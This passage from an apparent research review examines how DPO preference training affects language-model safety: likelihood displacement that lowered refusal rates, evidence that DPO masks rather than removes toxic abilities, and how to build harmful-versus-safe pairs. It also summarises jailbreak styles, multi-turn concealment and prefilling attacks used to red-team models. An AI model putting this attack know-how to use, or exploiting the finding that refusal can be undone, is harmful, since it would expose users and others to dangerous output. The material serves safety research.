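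The cause lies in how a model chooses its next token. It computes an internal vector $h$ and scores every token $z$ by multiplying $h$ with that token's own vector, $W_z$. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. If the token vectors stay fixed, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which changes the score of each token in proportion to:

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

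The subtraction removes whatever the two answers have in common. "No" and "Never" both have a negative meaning, so little of that meaning remains in the direction of the update.

Suppose each token vector has two numbers, one for negation and one for how plain the answer is. Let "No" be $(1, 0.5)$, "Never" $(1, -0.5)$ and "Yes" $(-1, 1)$. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(0, 1)$. For each unit of movement in that direction, the score of "No" rises by 0.5 and the score of "Yes" rises by 1. If the model starts with 60% on "No", 30% on "Yes" and 10% on "Never", the average score, weighted by those probabilities, rises by 0.55. The score of "No" rises by less than the average, so "No" becomes less likely, even though it is the chosen answer.

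For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\; \sum_{k'} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}} \Big\|^2$$

Each $h$ is the model's internal vector for the prompt and the response so far, just before it writes the next token. The first part of the formula measures how closely the vectors of the two responses align, and the second part subtracts the size of the sum of the chosen response's vectors. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, and the theory predicts that training on such a pair will lower the probability of the chosen one.

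The researchers tested this on two general preference datasets and three models. They ranked the pairs by CHES score and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. On one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the ranking matched the amount of displacement exactly in every model. Training on the lowest-scoring groups raised the probability of the chosen responses. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, so displacement depends on similarity in the model's internal vectors rather than in the wording.

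The score also has a length bias. Internal vectors in current models nearly always point in broadly similar directions, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the first part of the formula. A short refusal paired with a long harmful answer could therefore score high because of length alone. The researchers used a length-corrected version of the score for their safety experiment.

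### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues started with two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained on 85% of a set of 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench test set. For each prompt, they sampled two answers from the model itself. They used a judge model to label each answer as a refusal or not, and always preferred a refusal to an answer that complied. When both answers refused or both complied, they used a general-purpose reward model to choose the preferred one.

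This method made both models less safe, although it is a natural way to build safety data. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The training did not reward helpfulness, so the usual tradeoff between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

This probably happened because the models were already fairly safe. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. For those pairs, the loss raised the probability of one refusal and lowered that of the other, as with "No" and "Never", and complying answers became more likely. In one example, both of Gemma's answers to a request about infiltrating a government agency were refusals, but after training it supplied the steps.

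The researchers also tried three ways to prevent the drop. One added a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response. Another used "gold" pairs, in which human labellers had marked one answer as a refusal and the other as compliance. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores.

| Training | Chosen responses, Gemma-2B-IT (nats) | Chosen responses, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (nats) | Refusal rate |
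|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all self-generated pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell |
| The same, with an imitation term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose |

Filtering the training set down to 5%, or about 18 pairs, raised refusals more than the imitation term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Keeping more than that lowered the refusal rate and made the model less safe, because most of the extra pairs compared two answers of the same kind.

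The last row also shows that a fall in the chosen response's probability is not dangerous in itself. With the filtered pairs, the exact refusals in the data became far less likely, yet the models refused more often. The probability presumably went to refusals with other wording. Cherednichenko and Klypa's results fit this. When they trained Gemma 2 on PKU-SafeRLHF, DPO clearly lowered the probability of the chosen responses, but across all their models, DPO gave some of the best safety scores and raised over-refusal. A developer has to read or classify what the model writes to find out which kind of displacement has occurred.

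### Do rejected responses need to be harmful?

The refusal experiment seems to give a strong reason to attack the model first. Plain requests to a well-behaved model mostly produce pairs of refusals, while a successful jailbreak produces an answer that complies. The filtering results support this, since pairs with one refusal and one complying answer tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs with two answers of the same kind.

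But a harmful rejected response protects the model only if the chosen response contrasts with it. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal, the refusal rate also fell. Both answers in such a pair can be harmful, and making one of them more likely doesn't teach refusal. A developer who attacks the model and then uses the less harmful of two harmful answers as the chosen response could reproduce the problem.

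The gold pairs are weaker evidence than they seem. They had the right contrast, but the answers came from many other models and training used a learning rate one-fifth as high, and either difference could have contributed to the better result. A clean test would use the same model, learning rate and source of answers, and change only whether the rejected response is a refusal.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how harmful a rejected response should be, because its labels only separate refusals from everything else. A vague, useless reply to a dangerous request would count as a non-refusal. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement more generally to pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference signal. By that account, a partial refusal paired with a borderline completion could be a bad pair, while a clear refusal paired with a mildly harmful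 answer might still work well.

### Why the rejected response can dominate

The DPO gradient gives the chosen and rejected responses the same multiplier, but the rejected one often has more effect. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) explains this with an example in which the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response to 1 would add only 0.92 nats to the margin. Cutting the rejected response to 0.001 adds 4.6 nats, and cutting it further adds more without limit. The loss can therefore approach its minimum whatever happens to the chosen response's probability.

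They also differentiate the loss with respect to the probability of the rejected response itself:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

As the rejected response becomes less likely, the denominator shrinks and the derivative can become very large. Cho and colleagues conclude that this makes updates unstable.

That conclusion overstates the problem for a real network, because training adjusts parameters and doesn't adjust probabilities directly. If a token has probability $p$, a small increase in its score changes its log-probability at the rate $1-p$. The large factor cancels out, so this rate never exceeds 1.

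The imbalance remains in a milder form. If the model already gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.95, the upward push on that word's score has a strength of 0.05. If the first word of the harmful answer has a probability of 0.01, the downward push on its score has a strength of 0.99, about 20 times as much. This is common in safety training because the chosen response is often one the model would readily give, and the rejected response is one it would rarely give without an attack.

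By the same calculation, pushing one token down raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the token already most likely gains the most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is stronger when the rejected response is already unlikely. DPO keeps making the rejected response less likely, and squeezing can eventually make the chosen response less likely too.

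Squeezing can help or hurt safety, depending on the position in the text. If a model usually refuses, its most likely opening is a refusal, so making a harmful opening less likely strengthens the refusal. Halfway through a harmful answer, the most likely alternative may be another harmful sentence, so making the exact words less likely can shift the probability to a paraphrase.

The shrinking weight should limit all of this, but it may shrink too late. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studied models that handle both images and text. It found that "easy negatives", rejected responses that are already very unlikely under the model, could still produce a large, noisy gradient even when the loss on the pair was small. In the worked example above, the weight is still 0.039 after the harmful answer's log-probability has fallen by 30 nats, which makes the answer about ten trillion times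 less likely than at the start. Lowering its probability further does almost nothing for safety but still changes the model.

Mouiche and Bahi provide more direct evidence that this late pushing causes the damage. They weakened the push on a rejected response once it had become very unlikely. On the same Pythia model and data, the chosen responses then gained about 1.2 nats instead of losing 11.9, and unrelated responses lost between 1.4 and 3.9 nats instead of 27.6. The run that most damaged the chosen and unrelated responses also had the largest margin, 14.45, compared with 8.5 to 8.9 when the push was weakened.

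Several researchers have designed losses to limit displacement, including the one in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026). A related criticism of DPO has motivated researchers to train refusal and the unlearning of harmful text as two separate objectives.

### What changes inside the model

A model that gives harmful text a lower probability may still be able to write it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, an old 24-layer model with no safety training. They studied "toxic" text, which mostly means swearing, insults and sexual language.

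They produced the toxic text for the rejected side by steering GPT-2. They first trained a simple classifier, or probe, to detect toxicity from the model's internal activity, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then gave GPT-2 sentences from Wikipedia to continue. The ordinary continuation became the chosen response. For the rejected one, they used a technique called PPLM, which shifts the model's internal activity towards what the probe classifies as toxic while the model writes. This produced 24,576 pairs, though training converged after about 6,000.

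DPO cut the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, with only a small loss in general language quality. The researchers then looked for what had changed. Each layer of GPT-2 contains 4,096 units called neurons, each with two vectors. The key vector determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value vector is what an active neuron adds to the model's internal state. Some value vectors closely matched the toxicity probe and made toxic words more likely.

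These toxic value vectors were still there after training. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means the same direction. But many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in the model's internal state, which activated the toxic neurons less often. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

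To test this, Lee and colleagues took the seven neurons that best matched the probe and multiplied their key vectors by ten, which made them easier to activate. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and language quality hardly changed. This is good evidence that the ability had survived, but it does not prove that DPO works mainly by making those neurons less active, because strengthening a few toxic neurons this much could restore toxic output even if DPO works in some other way. The conference version of the paper also covers a larger model, Llama 2 7B.

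Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the narrower claim on four models, using the same set of pairs. They took each model from before DPO and set selected neurons to the activity levels they had after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting toxic neurons, changing those neurons alone should have produced most of the improvement. Changing the 256 most toxic ones produced only 2.5% to 24% of it:

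| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The older account best fits GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues examined most closely. It explains very little in Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2. Yang and colleagues found small shifts across nearly all neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts moved the model away from toxicity, and the rest moved it towards toxicity. They sorted the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether a neuron pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activity was positive or negative before training. Changing all four groups together reduced toxicity about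 as much as DPO, or more.

The match is less surprising given that the four groups contain only neurons that had moved in the helpful direction. Leaving out the others probably explains why the result sometimes beat DPO. Still, the experiment rules out a small set of toxic neurons as the main explanation. It also supports the broader point in the earlier paper. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as "thinly masked" and suggest that small disruptions almost anywhere in the model could bring them back.

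Both studies concern rude text continuations from models that had not learned to refuse. A chat model that gives dangerous instructions under a jailbreak may work differently. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) studies refusal directly in four model families. It identifies a direction in each model's internal activity that controls refusal before preference training, then checks whether pushing along that direction has the same effect afterwards. The effect persisted after DPO and after all but one of the other methods tested. DPO seems to reuse the model's existing refusal mechanism, so an attack that disables that mechanism could still work.

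If DPO mostly masks harmful abilities, later training on unrelated data might uncover them. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tested models with two kinds of jailbreak, one based on role-play and one that forbids refusals, before and after further fine-tuning on harmless data. DPO had the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared both before and after the fine-tuning, but its rate also rose the most, by an average of 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that increase may reflect DPO's low starting rate.

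## Which harmful responses teach the model most?

How useful a harmful response is for training depends on the chosen response it is paired with. If the two are too similar, training can make both less likely, which is the likelihood displacement described above. If they differ too obviously, the model can learn to distinguish them by tone, length or another model's phrasing, and learn little about harm. The loss falls in both cases, so a falling loss doesn't show that the pair is useful.

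### Seven ways to build a pair

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared seven ways of building safety pairs on six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first fine-tuned every model on 100,000 examples, half of them from PKU-SafeRLHF. Then they ran DPO on 10,000 pairs, using the same PKU-SafeRLHF prompts each time and changing only the source of the responses and how they picked the better one. Each trained model answered 100 AdvBench requests, and GPT-4o scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counting as a successful attack.

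| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success rate, average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own best answer, by reward model | Its own worst answer | 14% | 1–29% |
| Best answer from a pool of 11 models | Worst answer from the pool | 22% | 4–39% |
| The answer people preferred in the dataset | The other answer in the dataset | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best answer from a pool of six similar models | Worst answer from the pool | 28% | 3–45% |
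| GPT-4o's answer | The model's own answer | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger open model's answer | The model's own answer | 55% | 33–69% |
| The answer people preferred in the dataset | The model's own answer | 57% | 31–69% |

Pairs made only of self-generated responses gave the lowest rate in all six models. The paper identifies stronger models' answers as the worst option for the chosen response, but the dataset's preferred answers did about as badly. Models in the older Alpaca family wrote those answers, and people only picked between them. So the problem doesn't seem to depend on how strong the outside model is.

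The effect was specific to safety. It appeared again in a second safety run with prompts from HH-RLHF, but when Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 general-purpose prompts, the source of the responses hardly mattered. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, averaged between 56% and 58% on five standard tests under every method.

### Learning the wrong difference

Wang and colleagues think the models trained on mixed pairs learned to recognise the source of a response. The training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen side, but fell slowly and stayed fairly high with self-generated pairs.

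The DPO formula shows why a fast drop in loss is a bad sign. At a loss of 0.01, a pair's weight in the gradient is about 0.01, one-fiftieth of its starting value, so training on it changes the model almost no further. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in this study, reaching that loss takes a margin of about 46 nats, summed over all the tokens in both responses. If each response has 200 tokens, the model only has to make each token of the preferred response about 12% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 11% less likely. A slight shift towards GPT-4o's style could do that before the model learns anything about which requests are dangerous.

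The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate chosen from rejected responses, to measure how obvious the difference was. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cutoff, so it can only use simple cues. Its scores for the GPT-4o pairs clustered at 1 for chosen responses and 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap, while its scores for the self-generated pairs overlapped. Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier could separate the responses moderately well. When it could barely separate them, the pairs probably contained too little information about safety or had contradictory labels.

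The classifier can't show which cue the models learned, though. Clear refusals paired with clear instructions for crimes would also be easy to separate, because they differ in harmfulness, which is what the model should learn. Wang and colleagues tried to find the harmful cue by removing possible cues from one of the mixed datasets, where the attack success rate was 51%. The rate was 49% after matching the average length of the two sides, 60% after removing formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs that GPT-4 rated equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test prompts, none of these results is clearly different from the original 51%.

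The mixed pairs may also have done poorly because nobody checked that the rejected response was worse. In the three worst conditions, the model's own answer automatically became the rejected response. These models had already trained on safety data, so some of their answers were presumably refusals, and DPO would have made refusing less likely. A person or a reward model had compared the two responses in the four better conditions.

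The results from the two conditions that used the dataset's preferred answer as the chosen response fit either explanation. The rate was 26% when the rejected response also came from the dataset and 57% when it came from the model. Taking the rejected response from the model made the two sources differ, but it also removed the human check. Wang and colleagues describe a version of the GPT-4o pairs in which a reward model picks the better answer, which would help to separate the explanations, but their safety results don't include it.

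The fairest comparison for self-generated responses is therefore with the pool of 11 models, because a reward model selected the responses in both. The self-generated pairs still did better, by 10 to 15 percentage points for three models but by only 2 or 3 for the other three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The study also provides little evidence about the harmful answers themselves. The model under training generated the rejected responses in both the best condition and the three worst, so using its own responses does not guarantee success. The conditions differed in the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Li and colleagues' preference for self-generated refusals, described earlier, is consistent with this.

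The best-performing recipe also closely resembles the one that made Razin and colleagues' models less safe. The results probably differed because of the starting models, since Razin and colleagues' models refused so often that most pairs contained two refusals. If the models in *More is Less* complied more often, the best and worst of several samples would more often have differed in how harmful they were. A developer can check this before training by counting how many pairs contain both a refusal and a harmful answer.

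### Balancing the two responses

*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, from March 2026, looks for a mismatch in how the model itself processes the two responses. Its measure is the mutual information between a prompt $x$ and a response $y$:

$$I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

$H(y \mid x)$ is the model's average uncertainty about each next token of the response when it is given the prompt, and $H(y)$ is the same average without the prompt. The measure comparing them is high when the prompt removes much of the uncertainty. The paper calls this measure the model's "comprehension" of the response, but that name overstates what it shows, since a model can predict a stock refusal without understanding why the request is dangerous.

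In Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the safe response to an unsafe request tended to have the higher value. The paper suggests that cautious answers follow familiar patterns while harmful ones vary more. For safe requests the rejected response tended to score higher. The experiment described earlier, in which the half of the data with the larger mismatch produced larger margins but slightly worse safety, led the researchers to correct the mismatch during training. Their method, Balanced DPO, multiplies the two log-ratios in the DPO loss by separate weights:

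$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha} + I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2\,I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha} + I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}$$

The weights add up to 2, and the response with the higher mutual information gets the smaller one. If the safe response has twice the mutual information of the harmful one and $\alpha$ is 1.5, as in the paper, the upward push on the safe response falls to 0.52 times its usual strength and the downward push on the harmful response rises to 1.48 times. Another factor keeps the overall strength of each update the same as in ordinary DPO.

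For most unsafe requests, then, balancing means pushing harder on the harmful answer. That seems to go against Cho and colleagues, who blame DPO's problems on the excessive influence of rejected responses and propose a loss that limits it. The safety scores still improved. They give the share of harmful prompts that drew a safe response, so higher is better:

| Model | Test | Before training | DPO | Balanced DPO |
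|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | StrongREJECT | 80.5% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | PAIR attack | 58% | 76% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | StrongREJECT | 47.1% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR attack | 32% | 72% | 80% |
| Vicuna 7B | StrongREJECT | 67.5% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | PAIR attack | 44% | 56% | 58% |

The PAIR test used only 50 prompts, so the gain over DPO on Vicuna is a single prompt. The StrongREJECT gains are larger, but its prompts are plain harmful requests with no attack added. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from balancing. On Qwen 2, adding the weights alone raised the StrongREJECT score by 1.3 points, the scaling factor alone by 2.6, and both together by 8. The researchers ran only the unsafe half of XSTest, so a model that had simply become more likely to refuse would look just as good.

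Estimating the mutual information took 0.4 hours on top of 1.5 hours of training. Balanced DPO takes little compute to try, but developers can't use it to decide which harmful answers to collect.

### Choosing varied pairs

Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, address that choice more directly. They pooled about 259,000 pairs from five safety datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, HH-RLHF and Egida, and asked which 30,000 to keep. They represent each pair by the difference between the model's average internal vectors for its two responses:

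$$z = h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)$$

The direction of $z$ roughly indicates what the pair would teach. When the researchers inspected the main directions in the largest dataset, they labelled them with themes such as refusing fraud and refusing to plan violent crime. A pair's strength, $q$, measures how far it extends along the directions they keep, and $K$ measures how similar two pairs are, from 0 to 1. For two pairs, the quantity that the selection tries to maximise comes down to:

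$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1 - K^2)$$

Two strong but nearly identical pairs, each with a strength of 3 and with a similarity of 0.99, score about 1.6, while two weaker but different pairs, each with a strength of 2 and with a similarity of 0.1, score about 15.8. The algorithm extends this calculation to the whole set and adds one pair at a time, with a small bonus for strength.

On Llama 3.2 3B, the average attack success rate over four jailbreak benchmarks was 25% before training, 19% after training on 30,000 random pairs, and 3% after training on 30,000 selected pairs. Training on all 259,000 pairs lowered it to 2%. On Gemma 3 1B, training on the selected pairs gave a slightly lower rate than training on the full set (23% against 26%). Refusals of harmless requests on XSTest rose by 3 percentage points or less on both models, so a general increase in refusals probably doesn't explain the gains.

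Zhang and colleagues also tried selecting the strongest pairs without regard to variety. The attack success rate rose from 10.5% to 25.5% on WildJailbreak prompts and from 2.9% to 21.4% under AutoDAN, an attack that evolves its prompts over many rounds. They argue that these pairs are easy and very similar, so the model soon has nothing left to learn from them.

Another of the paper's results suggests that repetition does more harm than a large gap between the responses, though the result above looks like further evidence that large gaps are harmful. A variant that also ignored variety, but normalised the scores within each dataset before ranking the pairs, averaged 3.9% on Llama with 30,000 pairs, against 3.4% for the full method. With 10,000 pairs, where each redundant pair matters more, the variant fell further behind, at 9.2% against 4.4%.

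Clear contrast can still help. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, DPO worked better on a filtered set of contrasting PKU-SafeRLHF pairs than on the original pairs, and more pairs helped in both cases. *DOG-DPO* need not contradict this, because dropping ambiguous pairs is different from keeping only the most extreme ones. Ambiguous pairs may also be useful if the model is trained on them differently. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that about half the pairs in two general preference datasets had ratings less than one point apart. It proposes using DPO on the easy pairs and training the model only to imitate the chosen response on the difficult ones. For safety data, that would only make sense if the chosen response were safe.

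### Blatant or borderline?

None of these studies varies how harmful the rejected response is. A developer who has attacked a model might collect both a full set of dangerous instructions and a hesitant answer with one usable detail, and there are reasonable arguments for using either as the rejected example.

A blatantly harmful response leaves little doubt about what is wrong with it. Kim and Lee gave this reason for adding plainly toxic replies, and their model became less evasive than one trained with ordinary DPO. But they added a third reply to each example, so the improvement could have come from the extra data. The model may also almost never give such blatant responses, in which case making them rarer achieves little.

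A borderline completion is closer to the mistakes a partly trained model still makes. But it is also more similar to a good cautious answer, which raises the risk of displacement, and judges mislabel it more often.

The nearest experiment on rejected responses concerns general quality. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, which changed the results little. Improving the chosen responses while holding the rejected ones fixed helped consistently. They explain this with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss:

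$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities that a response appears among the chosen and rejected examples, respectively. If good responses are common among the chosen examples and rare among the rejected ones, the model will favour them, and the exact mix of bad responses matters less.

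That reasoning may not carry over to safety, where tests are meant to find rare bad answers, while general benchmarks mostly reward good ones. If every rejected response is blatantly harmful, borderline answers appear among neither the preferred nor the rejected responses, and the formula doesn't cover them. In a real network, training on blatant answers will also affect similar text, but a developer needs to know how far that effect reaches.

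Some methods include a severity grade in the loss. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used models that reason before answering to sample five responses to each of 3,000 harmful prompts. GPT-4o-mini scored the reasoning and the answer separately from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. Training then pushes the model towards a target share for each response, proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is the score and $\tau$ is 0.25.

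This method largely discards the differences between the lower scores. If the five responses score 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, their targets are about 98.2%, 1.8%, 0.03% and two numbers even closer to zero. All five start at 20%, so the first update pushes down a response scored 3 almost exactly as hard as one scored 1. The method cut unsafe final answers from an average of 59.9% to 1.1% in one 7-billion-parameter model. But the paper includes no version with simple safe and unsafe labels, so the grades may have contributed nothing.

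Yun and colleagues provide evidence about responses that are harmful in only one part. Before training, 25.2% of the model's responses to StrongREJECT prompts combined unsafe reasoning with a safe final answer. A judge that read only the answer would have rated them safe. When the researchers removed the loss term that trains the reasoning separately, an attack that writes the start of the model's response for it succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the full method. Harmful text in the reasoning was evidently worth training against, though the experiment varied only where the harm appeared, not how serious it was.

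*Beyond Seeing* (2026) uses severity more explicitly, though for models that describe things missing from an image. It requires a larger margin when the rejected response contains a worse error:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[m - \lambda \bar{S}]\big)$$

$\bar{S}$ is the severity, from 0 to 1, and $m$ is the usual DPO margin. With the paper's settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the most severe error starts with a gradient weight of 0.512 and a trivial one starts with 0.5, so a safety experiment with those settings would barely test whether severity matters.

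### What a clean test would hold fixed

To test this directly, researchers could take a set of harmful prompts and give each one a single chosen response, ideally a specific refusal that the model wrote itself. They could then train one copy of the model with blatantly harmful rejected responses, another with borderline ones and a third with a mixture. A fourth copy, trained with harmless but poor answers as the rejected responses, could show whether harm matters at all. The chosen response has to be safe in every version, since pairs of two unsafe responses are a separate problem, which a method called SafeDPO addresses.

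The rejected responses should all come from the model being trained. They should also be similar in length, in how probable the model finds them before training, and in how closely the model's internal representations of them resemble those of the chosen response. Matching them is hard because full instructions tend to be longer than hesitant answers and, in a model with some safety training, less likely. People should check the severity labels. Each version needs several training runs because differences of a few percentage points are common by chance.

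*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers prompts with images, already grades harmful responses as mildly, significantly or extremely harmful. It also separates bare refusals from those that give reasons, so researchers could use the same scale to keep the type of chosen response constant.

An attack success rate that counts only the worst answers, like the one in *More is Less*, would miss a shift from full to partial compliance. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) instead grades unsafe answers on four levels, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. The test would also need harmless prompts, because a model trained against borderline answers might give fewer such answers by refusing any request that looks harmful.

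## Does training on a fixed set of attacks make a model harder to jailbreak?

A developer can collect harmful responses once, using a fixed list of jailbreaks, and train the model on the resulting preference pairs. The model will probably learn to refuse those jailbreaks, but attackers can use others. The harder test is whether the model also refuses when both the jailbreak technique and the subject of the request are new.

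Researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center tested this with Egida, the dataset behind *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They trained four open models that their makers had already trained with DPO, then attacked the models with topics and jailbreaks absent from the training pairs.

### Building the Egida pairs

The researchers began with 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. They sorted the requests by hand into 27 topics, grouped these into nine broader ones, and disguised every request in 20 jailbreak styles. Each style is a reusable template or rewriting method, such as a fictional scene or an unusual format. With the plain requests included, the set has 61,830 prompts. The prompts are less varied than their number suggests, because each request appears in about 21 versions.

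Training used six of the broad topics and 11 of the styles, and the other three topics and nine styles appeared only in the test. A model might train on cybercrime and hate speech, then be tested on a request about illegal weapons in a style it hadn't seen. The test included the two styles that had worked best on the original models. The separation isn't complete, though, because one of those two came from the same published attack method as two of the training styles.

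The researchers then built a separate set of pairs for each target model:

1. They gave the model the training prompts and kept those that drew an unsafe answer. That answer became the rejected response.
2. They gave the plain version of each request to two other models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small, with an instruction to answer as safely as possible.
3. Llama Guard 3 checked both answers. If Mistral's was safe, it became the chosen response, because Mistral tended to explain more. Otherwise they used Phi's, which was often a one-line refusal.
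4. They attached the same chosen response to every disguised version of the request.

The prompt therefore keeps the disguise, while the chosen response addresses only the underlying request. The targets were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Each of the four models yielded between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs.

### Results on unfamiliar attacks

Training on the full set cut the attack success rate by 10% to 30% (apparently percentage points). According to the paper's summary, the most successful attack style worked about 5% of the time after training. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, although Qwen 2.5 7B kept improving steadily as the data grew. The largest of these runs cost only about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

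A success rate of 5% still leaves room for a persistent attacker. If each answer has an independent probability $a$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $n$ attempts is:

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

With $a$ at 5% and ten attempts, the chance is about 40%. The real figure is probably lower, because some prompts fail every time.

Egida works even though it pairs another model's answer with the target model's own answer, which was among the worst recipes in *More is Less*. An important difference is that *More is Less* always treated the target model's answer as the worse one, even if it was a refusal, while Egida uses that answer only if it is unsafe. This suggests that failing to check the answer's safety did more damage than mixing answers from different models, but the comparison is only indirect because the studies used different models and tests.

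The researchers also trained versions on as few as one topic or one attack style. Adding variety lowered the attack success rate in some cases, but not significantly, and adding more pairs had a stronger effect. This seems to conflict with *DOG-DPO*, in which pairs chosen for variety worked much better than random ones. But *DOG-DPO* measured variety by how pairs differ inside the model, not by topic or style. Requests about a single topic can still ask for very different things, so Egida's narrowest sets may have been more varied than their labels suggest.

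Success rates varied little by topic but greatly by attack style. The most effective styles also differed between models, even within the same family. This supports attacking the model being trained instead of reusing another model's failures.

Model family mattered more than size. The larger models were safer before training, but the Llama models improved much faster than the Qwen ones. After only 1,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper found nothing in the two families' technical reports to explain this.

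Comparing model families is fairer than comparing model sizes, because models of similar size had the same training settings. The large models had a learning rate ten times higher than the small ones and a batch size of 64 instead of 8. One pass through 2,000 pairs therefore meant 250 updates for a small model and about 31 for a large one. Llama 3.1 70B ended up safest, though it also began to refuse more harmless requests.

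In another experiment, the researchers replaced some of the harmful examples with ordinary preference data. Every mixture they tried protected less against attacks than harmful examples alone, so they advise against mixing. That advice follows only if attack resistance is the only goal, since developers usually add ordinary data to protect the model's other abilities.

### Conversations that hide their purpose

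Reductions can be much larger when the test attacks resemble the training attacks. In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks that conceal the user's purpose over several conversation turns. They combined 1,400 harmful actions with 40 conversation scenarios to make 56,000 attacks. For training, they took 11,200 attacks that had succeeded and paired each harmful answer with a safe one from Llama 3.1 405B.

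DPO on these pairs cut the attack success rate from 19.8% to 1.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 37.9% to 1.3% in the 70B version, and from 50.2% to 0.1% in the 405B version. Scores for reasoning and following instructions changed little. The 5,539 test attacks were not in the training data, but they came from the same 40 scenarios. A model could do well by recognising the scenario, so the near-zero rates are weak evidence that the models would resist attacks that hide a harmful purpose in other ways.

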